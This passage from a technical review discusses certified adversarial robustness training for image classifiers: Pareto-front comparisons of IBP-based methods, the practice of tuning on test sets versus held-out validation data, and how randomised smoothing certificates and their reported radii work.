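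The shared training schedule could favour one method too. It mostly follows the one De Palma and colleagues chose for their experiments with MTL-IBP and related losses. Zhang and colleagues had found that a schedule that improved CROWN-IBP on MNIST made IBP worse. If something similar happened here, IBP would do better with its own schedule, and its remaining deficit would shrink further. The schedule can hardly explain the eight-point gap at 2/255, but its effect could easily exceed the gap of a tenth of a point at 8/255.

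Mao and colleagues also did all their tuning on the images they used for the final evaluation, as earlier papers had done. This can raise the reported scores.

Mao and colleagues included only methods based on IBP, which limits what the benchmark can show about the state of the art. They describe these methods as universally better than the alternatives, but SORTNET's result shows that this is wrong at 8/255. Li and colleagues' leaderboard also listed 40.06% for another network with specially designed layers. The benchmark also uses CNN7 for almost all its results. The CNN5 experiment covers only three of the six methods, so it cannot show whether the full ranking holds on other architectures.

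The search optimized only certified accuracy, and many of the gains came with lower clean accuracy. Of the 30 retuned networks, 14 are better than the published ones on both clean and certified accuracy, two are worse on both, and the other 14 are better on one and worse on the other. This trade-off was most common on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where SABR, STAPS, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP all gained certified accuracy and lost between 1.3 and 3.9 points of clean accuracy. For those networks, the higher certified accuracy may partly reflect a different weighting of the two goals. In 2025 Kaulen and Hoos released CTRAIN, a second library for certified training, and a year later they and Shavit used it to compare methods on both goals at once.

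## 2026: comparing methods over the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy

CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shows what goes wrong when researchers tune for one goal and the other suffers. When Mao and colleagues retuned the method, certified accuracy rose from the published 53.97% to 57.11%, but clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60%. Anyone who adds up the two accuracies will prefer the published network, and anyone who gives certified accuracy more than about 56% of the weight will prefer the retuned one. The measurements can't settle which weight is right. (The networks also differ in architecture and verifier, so tuning explains only part of the difference.)

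Two methods are hard to rank if each has one reported network and neither network is better on both clean and certified accuracy. Their ranking may only reflect what each author tuned for. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kaulen and colleagues therefore proposed comparing all the trade-offs that each method can reach. Their search found a CROWN-IBP network with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, which beats both earlier networks on both measures.

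### Pareto fronts

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. Zhang and colleagues trained their large network with CROWN-IBP at 2/255 under three settings of κ, the weight on the clean loss:

| κ during training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Falling from 1 to 0.5 | 73.81% | 49.47% |
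| Zero throughout | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| Falling from 1 to 0 | 71.09% | 53.57% |

The network with κ at zero dominates the one with κ falling from 1 to 0, but not the one with κ falling to 0.5, which has higher clean accuracy. These last two networks, with κ at zero and κ falling to 0.5, form the Pareto front. Later papers quoted only the network with κ at zero.

One measure of a front's size is its hypervolume, the area it dominates. With accuracies written as fractions, the network with κ at zero covers a rectangle of 0.7152 × 0.5397 = 0.386. The network with higher clean accuracy adds a strip of (0.7381 − 0.7152) × 0.4947 = 0.011, for a total of 0.397. A new network increases the area only if no network on the front already matches or beats it on both clean and certified accuracy.

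Fronts also let readers compare methods at a fixed level of clean or certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2019, with 33 settings of κ for each method. At 30% certified accuracy, CROWN-IBP had a clean accuracy of roughly 55%, against 45% for IBP. They varied only κ, whereas Kaulen and colleagues tuned all settings together.

### The search

For each method and benchmark, the procedure of Kaulen and colleagues runs as follows:

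1. A program trains ten random configurations. It measures their clean accuracy and estimates their certified accuracy with cheap bounds (IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN for the images still undecided).
2. It fits a Gaussian process to each measure. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried configuration and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. It trains the configuration with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2, until it has trained 100 configurations.
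4. The researchers run this search with three seeds and merge the three fronts into one.
5. If the front has more than five configurations, they group those with nearly identical scores and pick one from each group at random. The complete verifier αβ-CROWN then checks the chosen networks, with a limit of 1000 seconds per image.

The search counts only networks that reach a minimum clean and certified accuracy. These minimums are 60% and 40% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40% and 25% at 8/255, and 20% and 15% on Tiny ImageNet. Without them, the program could use its trials on networks with high clean accuracy and almost no certificates.

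All networks in the main experiments are CNN7s. Kaulen and colleagues included IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP but not TAPS or STAPS. They tuned on the test images.

The fast bounds in step 1 save a lot of computation, but for some methods they poorly predict how complete verification would rank the networks. Kaulen and colleagues compared the two rankings for the networks on each front. The rank correlation was perfect for IBP at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, over ten networks, and 0.39 for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, over seven. Networks trained with MTL-IBP and SABR depend heavily on complete verification, so the search may have discarded some of these methods' best configurations. The correlations are rough, though, because they cover only a few networks that had all done well in the search.

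### What the fronts look like

The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for the networks at the two ends of each front and for the single network from Mao and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Method | Mao and colleagues | Front, highest clean accuracy | Front, highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
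| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
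| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remain when the four fronts are combined. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, with SABR better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. The evidence for SABR's advantage is stronger. One SABR network, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, beats the MTL-IBP network with the highest clean accuracy on both measures, by 0.42 and 1.29 points respectively. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is 0.12 points, or twelve test images.

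CROWN-IBP improved most on this benchmark. One network on its front matches the 57.11% certified accuracy of Mao and colleagues' network, and its clean accuracy is ten points higher (77.69% against 67.60%). CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy is now 3.67 points below MTL-IBP's, compared with 7.30 points before. IBP's best certified accuracy stayed at 55.99%, although its clean accuracy at that level rose by 1.69 points.

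At 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods. Those with the highest clean accuracy come from IBP and CROWN-IBP, and those with higher certified accuracy come from SABR and MTL-IBP. The differences are modest. An MTL-IBP network has 54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy, while an IBP network has 50.98% and 35.35%. The gap in clean accuracy is therefore 3.20 points, compared with 5.77 in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues.

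The two methods complement each other most clearly on Tiny ImageNet, where SABR's clean accuracy is 2.47 points higher and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 1.81 points higher. In the earlier benchmark, SABR was 6.77 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy, and most of that gap disappeared with a wider search.

On MNIST at 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the combined front. IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the published comparison, 94.00%, with a verification limit of only 300 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark and urge caution about small gains. Their table gives SABR's previously published certified accuracy as 92.98% instead of 93.40%, so the improvement to 93.43% looks like almost half a point when it is 0.03 points, or three test images.

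### Were the older methods under-tuned?

In a lay summary, Kaulen and colleagues write that earlier evaluations often underestimated certified training methods, "especially older ones". That fits CIFAR-10 but not Tiny ImageNet, where the best certified accuracy rose by 7.90 points for SABR, a newer method, and by 0.06 for the older CROWN-IBP. The abstract's claim that earlier advances were smaller than assumed also doesn't fit every result. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in best certified accuracy grew slightly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 8.42 to 8.62 points, and on Tiny ImageNet it grew from 7.91 to 8.85.

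They also write that their fronts dominate the results from the literature in nearly all scenarios. Their appendix pairs each of 24 earlier results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with a network from the new front, and the new network dominates in 19 cases. Four of the five exceptions concern SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255, and in one of them the older MTL-IBP network, with 54.28% clean and 35.41% certified accuracy, dominates the new one. A search can only give a lower bound on the front a method can reach, and this one missed better configurations that others had already found.

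The gains are unlikely to come from better code. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations with their own library, CTRAIN, and verified the resulting networks with CROWN bounds. Where the published results used similar verification, the CTRAIN results were close to them or lower. At 8/255, for example, MTL-IBP reached 32.33% with CTRAIN, against a published 34.64%. Kaulen and colleagues also handled batch normalisation in the earlier ways, without the changes by Mao and colleagues, so those changes were not needed for the higher scores.

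Part of CROWN-IBP's gain may come from using a different version of the method. Mao and colleagues used loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the training loss directly instead of computing a bound for every class. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. They also used a different verifier on faster hardware. It would therefore be wrong to credit the search with the full 3.83-point gain at 2/255, from 57.11% to 60.94%.

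### Which settings mattered

Kaulen and colleagues used fANOVA to find out which settings most affected the results. It fits a model to the scores from a search and estimates how much of the variance in the model's predictions each setting explains. For IBP, the starting and final values of κ were among the most important settings on every benchmark, and κ also mattered for CROWN-IBP. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues lowered κ gradually during ramp-up, but later work stopped doing so, which Kaulen and colleagues argue was a mistake.

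According to their appendix, both Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues trained without any clean loss after warm-up. For Mao and colleagues this is not quite right, since they also tried constant κ values up to 0.3. But the new search chose values far outside that range. In the CROWN-IBP network with 60.94% certified accuracy, κ started at 0.85 and apparently ended at about 0.63. (The appendix seems to list final values as fractions of the starting value, because some of them would otherwise be higher than the start, which the search does not allow.)

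It is less clear that changing κ during training matters. In the CROWN-IBP network with the highest clean accuracy at 2/255, κ fell only from 1 to about 0.96. The results show that a large weight on the clean loss can work well, but a constant weight of the same size might work equally well. Retraining the best configurations with κ fixed at its average value could test this.

The search also found values of β, the weight on CROWN-IBP's tighter bound, close to those Zhang and colleagues used in 2019. They had set β to 1 at radius 2/255 and to 0 at 8/255. In the search, the final β was between 0.87 and 1 in the listed networks at 2/255, and close to zero at 8/255. Later work kept β at 1 throughout, which may help explain why CROWN-IBP did so badly at 8/255 in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues.

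The size of the small box in SABR and the weight α on the IBP loss in MTL-IBP were highly important on every benchmark. Training at a larger radius than the test radius also strongly influenced results for several methods. Better MTL-IBP results at 2/255 came with four or five warm-up epochs, whereas earlier work had used at most one. Earlier papers also used the Adam optimiser, but 28 of the 35 configurations listed in the appendix use its variants AdamW or RAdam.

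These importance scores depend on the ranges searched and on which configurations the program tried within them. They help in deciding what to tune, but they do not measure the effect of changing one setting in a good configuration.

### Limits of the search space

All four methods got 300 trials, but CROWN-IBP had one more setting to tune than IBP, and SABR and MTL-IBP had two more, so the same number of trials covered their larger search spaces less thoroughly. However, IBP trials take less computing time. At 2/255, the search took 96 hours for IBP and 237 for MTL-IBP, so IBP could have run about 740 trials in the time MTL-IBP took. Neither equal trials nor equal computing time is obviously fair.

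The limits placed on individual settings may have mattered more. SABR with a full-sized box is the same as IBP, and so is MTL-IBP with α at 1, so both methods would do at least as well as IBP in a thorough enough search that included these settings. But the search covered only box sizes up to half the full radius and values of α up to 0.5. It also included κ only for IBP and CROWN-IBP, so SABR and MTL-IBP could not use the clean loss after warm-up. These restrictions may explain IBP's advantage at high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One listed SABR network and one listed MTL-IBP network at 8/255 use the upper limit of 0.5, which supports this explanation.

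On Tiny ImageNet, both MTL-IBP networks have α at 0.001, the smallest value the search allowed. A smaller α puts more weight on attacked images and would probably raise clean accuracy, so a wider search range might shrink SABR's advantage there. But SABR's box size is also at its minimum in two of the three listed networks, so SABR might improve too.

### Luck on a Pareto front

A front is still a selection of the best from 300 training runs. If all 300 configurations were equally good, and their clean and certified accuracies varied independently by chance, the front would contain 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/300, or about 6.3, networks on average. These would look like a trade-off although there was none. Most fronts in the table span several points on each measure, which is too much for chance. But the two MTL-IBP networks on Tiny ImageNet differ by only 0.05 points on one measure and 0.22 on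 the other, so that front is practically a single point.

Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their selected configurations were lucky, but they count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed across seeds. This threshold is too low for single runs, because two equally good configurations with that standard deviation would differ by more than 0.5 points about half the time. Even by this standard, MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in certified accuracy at 2/255 is not significant.

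In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) propose a way to show how much a front depends on luck. They take the configurations that form a front on the tuning data and measure them again on new data, where some may dominate others. Dropping the dominated ones overstates the result, because a user might have picked one of them. They therefore draw an optimistic front, containing the configurations that no other selected configuration dominates on the new data, and a pessimistic front, containing those that dominate none of the others. One method counts as better if the area under its pessimistic front exceeds the area under the other's optimistic front.

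They tried this on a credit risk data set, using random search to tune a random forest and a linear classifier for two conflicting measures. After 200 trials, the random forest was better, since its pessimistic area (0.606) was larger than the linear classifier's optimistic area (0.599). After 500 trials, the random forest's front had improved on the tuning data, but its pessimistic area had dropped to 0.572 and the comparison was no longer conclusive. The effect should be smaller with 10,000 test images, but the same calculation would work for certified networks retrained with new seeds.

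Merging the three searches for each method also hides how much the results vary from one search to another, a source of variation that Bouthillier and colleagues had measured on other tasks. Each search of 100 trials produced its own front, so Kaulen and colleagues could report the three fronts separately without further training, although they would need to run the complete verifier on more networks to compare final certified accuracies.

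### What the comparison costs

For the four methods on CNN7, the searches on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet took about 7,500 hours and complete verification took another 7,200, with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor per experiment. Together, they would take about twenty months on a single processor. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took more than four times as long as the search, while on Tiny ImageNet the search took three times as long as verification.

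Kaulen and colleagues recommend saving time on verification first. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, cutting the time limit from 1000 to 100 seconds reduced verification from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. They describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of six to seven. Including the search, the total time for MTL-IBP falls by a factor of about 3.5. On Tiny ImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to preserve the fronts, and verification time fell by only about half.

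Shorter searches are riskier. Going from 50 to 100 trials per seed increased the hypervolume by only 1.5% for MTL-IBP at 2/255, but by 9% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet. CROWN-IBP at 2/255 gained almost 3% in the last 25 trials, so more trials would probably have improved it further.

An alternative to the full search is to start from a well-tuned configuration and vary only the setting that controls the trade-off, which takes about a fifteenth as many training runs. Kaulen and colleagues tried this for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, training 20 networks with different values of α and keeping the other published settings. Judged by CROWN bounds, the full search did better in places at 2/255, but at 8/255 it was only competitive with the 20 networks. This sweep depends on the earlier tuning of the published settings, so it is not a fair way to compare a mature method with a new one. But an author who has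 already tuned a method could use it to report a front instead of a single point.

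## Tuning on the test set and tuning on held-out data

Such a sweep starts from published settings that were probably themselves chosen for their scores on the test images. In most of machine learning, researchers fit a network to a training set, compare configurations on a separate validation set, and use the test set only to measure the chosen configuration. In certified training, researchers have usually used the test set to choose the configuration as well.

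### How the papers describe the practice

Mao and colleagues write that they train on the training set and "certify on the validation set, as adopted in the literature", citing the papers that introduced short IBP training, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, this "validation set" is almost certainly the official test set, with no separate test set kept in reserve. Both datasets come with only a training set and a test set of 10,000 images. Their counts for two verifiers on CIFAR-10 add up to exactly 10,000, and elsewhere they call the 10,000 MNIST images "the test set". The word "validation" may come from Tiny ImageNet, whose test labels are not public, so researchers evaluate on its official validation images.

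Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted the training images. They therefore adjusted the penalty on the weights until performance on the training and "validation" images roughly matched. For IBP, they list results for several penalty strengths on each of the five benchmarks. The strength they chose always has the highest certified accuracy on the evaluation images, or ties for it.

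On MNIST at 0.3, the four strengths they list gave 93.56%, 93.82%, 93.66% and 93.76%, in order of increasing strength. There is no clear trend, and the best score is 0.12 points above the average. Given the standard deviation that Mao and colleagues measured on this benchmark, the best of four runs that differed only in their seed would beat the average by about 0.10 points. The search may therefore have found a lucky run rather than a better penalty.

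Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set, to keep their results comparable with earlier work. They call the practice "seemingly common" and "clearly problematic". In an appendix on the variance of their results, they note that the final evaluation used a test set "not seen during training". No network was trained on those images, but the search had already used them to score 300 configurations for each method.

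### The 2026 experiment

To find out how much this matters, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at both radii with a validation set. They set aside a random 20% of the training images for tuning, which left 40,000 for training and made the validation set as large as the test set. They then ran the complete verifier on the resulting fronts with the usual limit of 1000 seconds per image.

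At 2/255, every front tuned on the test set strictly dominated the corresponding front tuned on validation images. The main text says this was always the case, but for 8/255 the appendix says "almost always" and the caption there says "most of the time". Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance, but they show the gap only in plots, without giving numbers.

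Some gap would be expected even if both searches found equally good networks, because one of them picks its networks by their scores on the same images used in the comparison. The overlap between networks gives a rough ceiling on how much of the gap selection can explain. For an average pair of Mao and colleagues' networks, the sampling error that the two do not share is about 0.28 points per network at 2/255 and 0.24 at 8/255. The best of 300 equally good networks would be expected to lead the average by 2.9 times that error, or about 0.8 points at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255.

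The true effect is probably smaller, because the configurations in a search differ in quality and networks trained with the same method probably overlap more. If the fronts lie much more than 0.8 points apart in certified accuracy, selection on the test images cannot explain the whole gap.

### The effect of a smaller training set

One possible explanation is the amount of training data. Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the chosen configurations on all 50,000 training images before the final evaluation. If they did not, the experiment compares networks trained on 40,000 images with networks trained on 50,000. Networks usually improve with more data, so the validation-tuned fronts would have been worse even without a selection effect.

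The difference between the two radii fits this explanation. Losing a fifth of the training images should hurt a network more if it overfits them. Mao and colleagues chose a positive weight penalty for all six certified training methods at 2/255 and for none at 8/255, which suggests that overfitting is the bigger problem at the smaller radius. Kaulen and colleagues also found the more consistent gap at 2/255. This is only weak evidence, because the upper bound on the selection effect is also slightly higher at that radius.

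If they did retrain, the comparison has a different flaw. The test-tuned front includes networks from the search that scored well partly by chance. Retrained networks would lose that advantage, and the gap would include this loss.

If Kaulen and colleagues saved the networks from their second search, they could measure the selection effect by itself without any new training. They could score every network on the test set with the fast bounds, form one front from the validation scores and another from the test scores, and then run complete verification on both fronts using the test set. The amount of training data could not explain any difference between the fronts, because all the networks were trained on the same 40,000 images.

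Even a large selection effect would not change which method is better if it raised every method's scores equally. Kaulen and colleagues compare each method's two fronts but do not use the validation-tuned fronts to re-rank the methods.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

Researchers in other areas have studied the reuse of test sets for longer. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the classifiers kept nearly the same order. Classifiers that scored higher on the old images tended to lose less on the new ones. If classifiers had been overfitted to the old test sets, the latest ones should have lost more. Recht and colleagues attributed the drops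 to the new images being slightly harder.

This suggests that a decade of test-set tuning had little effect on rankings by clean accuracy. But the classifiers in that comparison often differed by several points. An effect too small to notice on ImageNet could still reverse the order of certified training methods at 8/255, where the published gaps are much smaller.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that during adversarial training, robustness to attacks on test images often peaks partway through and then declines. Stopping ordinary PGD training early matched the gains of nearly all the newer methods they considered. Comparing one method's best epoch with another's last epoch can therefore show progress where there is none. They also showed that researchers can choose a good stopping point with a small validation set instead of the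 test set.

Tuning can also overfit validation data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large collection of earlier tuning experiments. The harm was usually mild, but in about a tenth of cases the configuration with the best validation score did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. An untouched test set still shows how well the chosen configuration actually performs.

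### Held-out tuning with certified training losses

At least one group has tuned certified training losses on validation data. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) did so in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, where they asked whether these losses can also make networks more robust to attacks.

De Palma and colleagues trained a deep residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with MTL-IBP and with a related loss, Exp-IBP. Exp-IBP multiplies the attack loss, raised to the power 1 − α, by the IBP loss, raised to the power α. They tuned both methods for certified accuracy under IBP bounds and plotted the results on validation images. Certified accuracy reached almost 20% with Exp-IBP but was practically zero with MTL-IBP. They attribute the difference to the very large IBP bounds of deep networks, which can make the MTL-IBP loss either insensitive to the bounds or explode.

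They report results on the official test set in other experiments, including one on preventing a sudden collapse of robustness during training. They measured the training time per epoch on 80% of the training set, which suggests they held out the other 20%, the same share as Kaulen and colleagues.

Their work shows that held-out tuning is practical with these losses, but their task required less computation than usual. Training took 30 epochs, compared with 160 or more in the CIFAR-10 benchmarks, and they evaluated networks mainly with attacks, which take far less time than complete verification. Authors who want high certified accuracy need a way to limit verification time during tuning.

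Their results also show that the validation score has to measure the property the tuning is meant to improve. When they tuned α for tight bounds, accuracy under attack was often much lower than without any IBP loss, but the same losses could improve on the original attack-based training when α was tuned for accuracy under attack.

### A procedure that keeps the test set separate

An author could combine the search of Kaulen and colleagues with held-out data as follows:

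1. Set aside 5,000 to 10,000 training images at random as a validation set, and use the same images for every method.
2. Search for good configurations by training on the remaining images and scoring each network on the validation set with cheap bounds.
3. Run a complete verifier with a short time limit on the best candidates, still on the validation images, and choose the configurations to report.
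4. Retrain the chosen configurations on all the training images with at least three seeds.
5. Certify every retrained network once on the test set with the full time limit, and report all the results.

The third step is necessary because bounds that take little compute ranked some networks poorly, notably those trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255. The average rank correlation between these bounds and complete verification was still 0.76 across the twelve fronts of Kaulen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

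The extra work takes little computing time. The table gives estimates of the computing time for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, based on the times that Kaulen and colleagues report. The estimates assume ten candidates, a short limit of 100 seconds, and three final configurations with three seeds each.

| Step | Tuning on the test set | Held-out tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Search with 300 training runs | 237 hours | 237 hours |
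| Verifying ten candidates with the short limit | | 208 hours |
| Retraining three configurations with three seeds | | 7 hours |
| Final verification at 1000 seconds per image | 1,315 hours (ten networks) | 1,183 hours (nine networks) |
| Total | 1,552 hours | 1,635 hours |

Held-out tuning takes about 5% longer in this example and gives a mean and a spread for each reported configuration, but the front has three configurations instead of ten. Final verification of all ten with three seeds each would take about 3,900 hours, or about 620 with the short limit.

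A smaller validation set leaves more images for training and takes less time to verify, but makes the choice of configuration less reliable. For two networks that differ as much as an average pair from Mao and colleagues at 2/255, the standard error of the difference in certified accuracy is 0.39 points with 10,000 images and 0.55 with 5,000. Another option is to draw a new split for every configuration, so that the search cannot adapt to one set of images. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues recommended this in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024).

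Retraining on more data also changes the training schedule. With the batch size of 512 that Kaulen and colleagues used, 160 epochs give 12,500 weight updates on 40,000 images and 15,625 on 50,000. The author should decide before the final run whether to keep the number of epochs or the number of updates fixed. The best weight penalty may also be smaller with more data, but no validation set is left to check this. If a retrained network performs badly, the author should report it along with the others, since replacing it after seeing its test score would bring back the selection effect.

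No procedure can undo the choices that earlier authors made on the test set. CNN7 became the standard network partly because of its test scores, and anyone who starts from published settings also inherits choices based on test scores. Kaulen and colleagues reduce this dependence by starting their search from random configurations and using no published ones, although they designed the search ranges to include the published values.

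The main obstacle to tuning on held-out images is probably the comparison with earlier results. An author who tunes a new method on held-out images but quotes test-tuned figures for its competitors puts the new method at a disadvantage that could cancel out a gain of half a point. To avoid this, the author would have to retune the competing methods on the same held-out images, which would take several hundred to more than a thousand hours per method at 2/255.

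## 2019 to 2026: reporting in randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks

Most of those hours go into complete verification, but two other kinds of certified defence don't need it. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and derives a certificate from how often its predictions agree. Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, so a single run is enough for a certificate.

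Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks usually certify robustness to perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the change δ, so their results cannot be compared with those for CNN7. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 steps each.

### How randomised smoothing certifies an image

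The method starts from any base classifier and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier's answer for an image is the class that the base classifier gives most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for such classifiers. They certify an image as follows:

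1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of that class. The bound is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise, abstain.

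With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The formula comes from the worst case, the base classifier whose probability of giving the original class falls most when an attacker shifts the image by δ. This classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

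The second step uses new copies to avoid a selection effect. Using the same copies to pick the class and measure its frequency would tend to overestimate that frequency.

These certificates also differ from those in earlier sections in that each has a small probability of being wrong. Among 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. A deterministic proof remains valid even if researchers train many networks and report only one, but repeating a randomised certification can make the result less reliable. If someone certified the same image ten times with fresh noise and kept the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate could rise to almost 1%.

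### The cap on the radius

Even if the base classifier gives the same answer for all N noisy copies of an image, its true probability of giving that answer on any one copy may be slightly below 1. The lower confidence bound is then α^(1/N), so no image can get a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). The table gives this cap for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies per image | Cap | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 1 |
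|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the cap on the certified radius by only 0.6σ. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000.

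The cap makes a plot of certified accuracy against radius drop suddenly to zero. A reader who does not know the sample count could mistake this drop for a weakness of the network. The sample count also affects certified radii far below the cap, because fewer noisy copies of an image give a looser confidence bound.

### Noise levels and the best result at each radius

A higher σ raises the cap but makes images harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained classifiers at several noise levels, and their ImageNet summary lists the best one at each radius. The next table compares that summary with the results for each noise level in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

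| Radius | Best over σ (Cohen and colleagues) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | | 66.7% | 57.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 49.4% | 45.8% | 37.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0% | 37.2% | 32.6% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 12.2% |

The second column is an upper envelope, meaning it takes the highest of several classifiers' curves at each radius. No single classifier achieves all four values. The classifier with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has 0% at radius 1, and the one with 12% at radius 3 has only 38% at radius 0.5.

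Running all three classifiers and picking the one with the largest radius for each image would not achieve the envelope either. An attacker's change to the image could make the system pick a different noise level, and each certificate covers only one noise level. Sun and colleagues write that early attempts to vary the noise level from image to image usually invalidated the proof, although sound methods now exist.

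Cohen and colleagues state the noise level and clean accuracy for every row of their summary, so readers can see that the rows describe different classifiers. One row appears to contain an error. It lists the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, with 57% clean accuracy, but the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91. The 19% matches the classifier with σ = 1, whose clean accuracy is 44%.

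An envelope is still a fair way to show what a method can achieve at each radius taken separately, provided that competing methods can choose from the same number of noise levels. Someone who needs robustness at one known radius can choose σ for that radius, just as researchers train a separate CNN7 for 2/255 and 8/255.

### Test subsets and other choices

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images. Each image took 110 seconds on the graphics processor they used, so the 500 took about 15 hours, whereas all 50,000 validation images would have taken about two months. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 49% has a standard error of 2.2 points. For CIFAR-10, they certified the full test set, at 15 seconds per image.

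A user who only wants predictions needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but at α = 0.001 the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. Accuracy reported with 100,000 copies may therefore be higher than a user gets in practice.

Papers can also choose which formula to use for the radius. The usual one assumes that whenever the base classifier does not give the top class, it gives the same other class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares this simplification with the full formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where p is the probability of the top class and q is that of the runner-up. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the simplified radius is 0.25σ and the full one is 0.77σ. The full formula can even certify images for which p is below one half. It also requires a reliable upper bound on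 q, but a paper that uses it can report larger radii for the same network.

### Average certified radius

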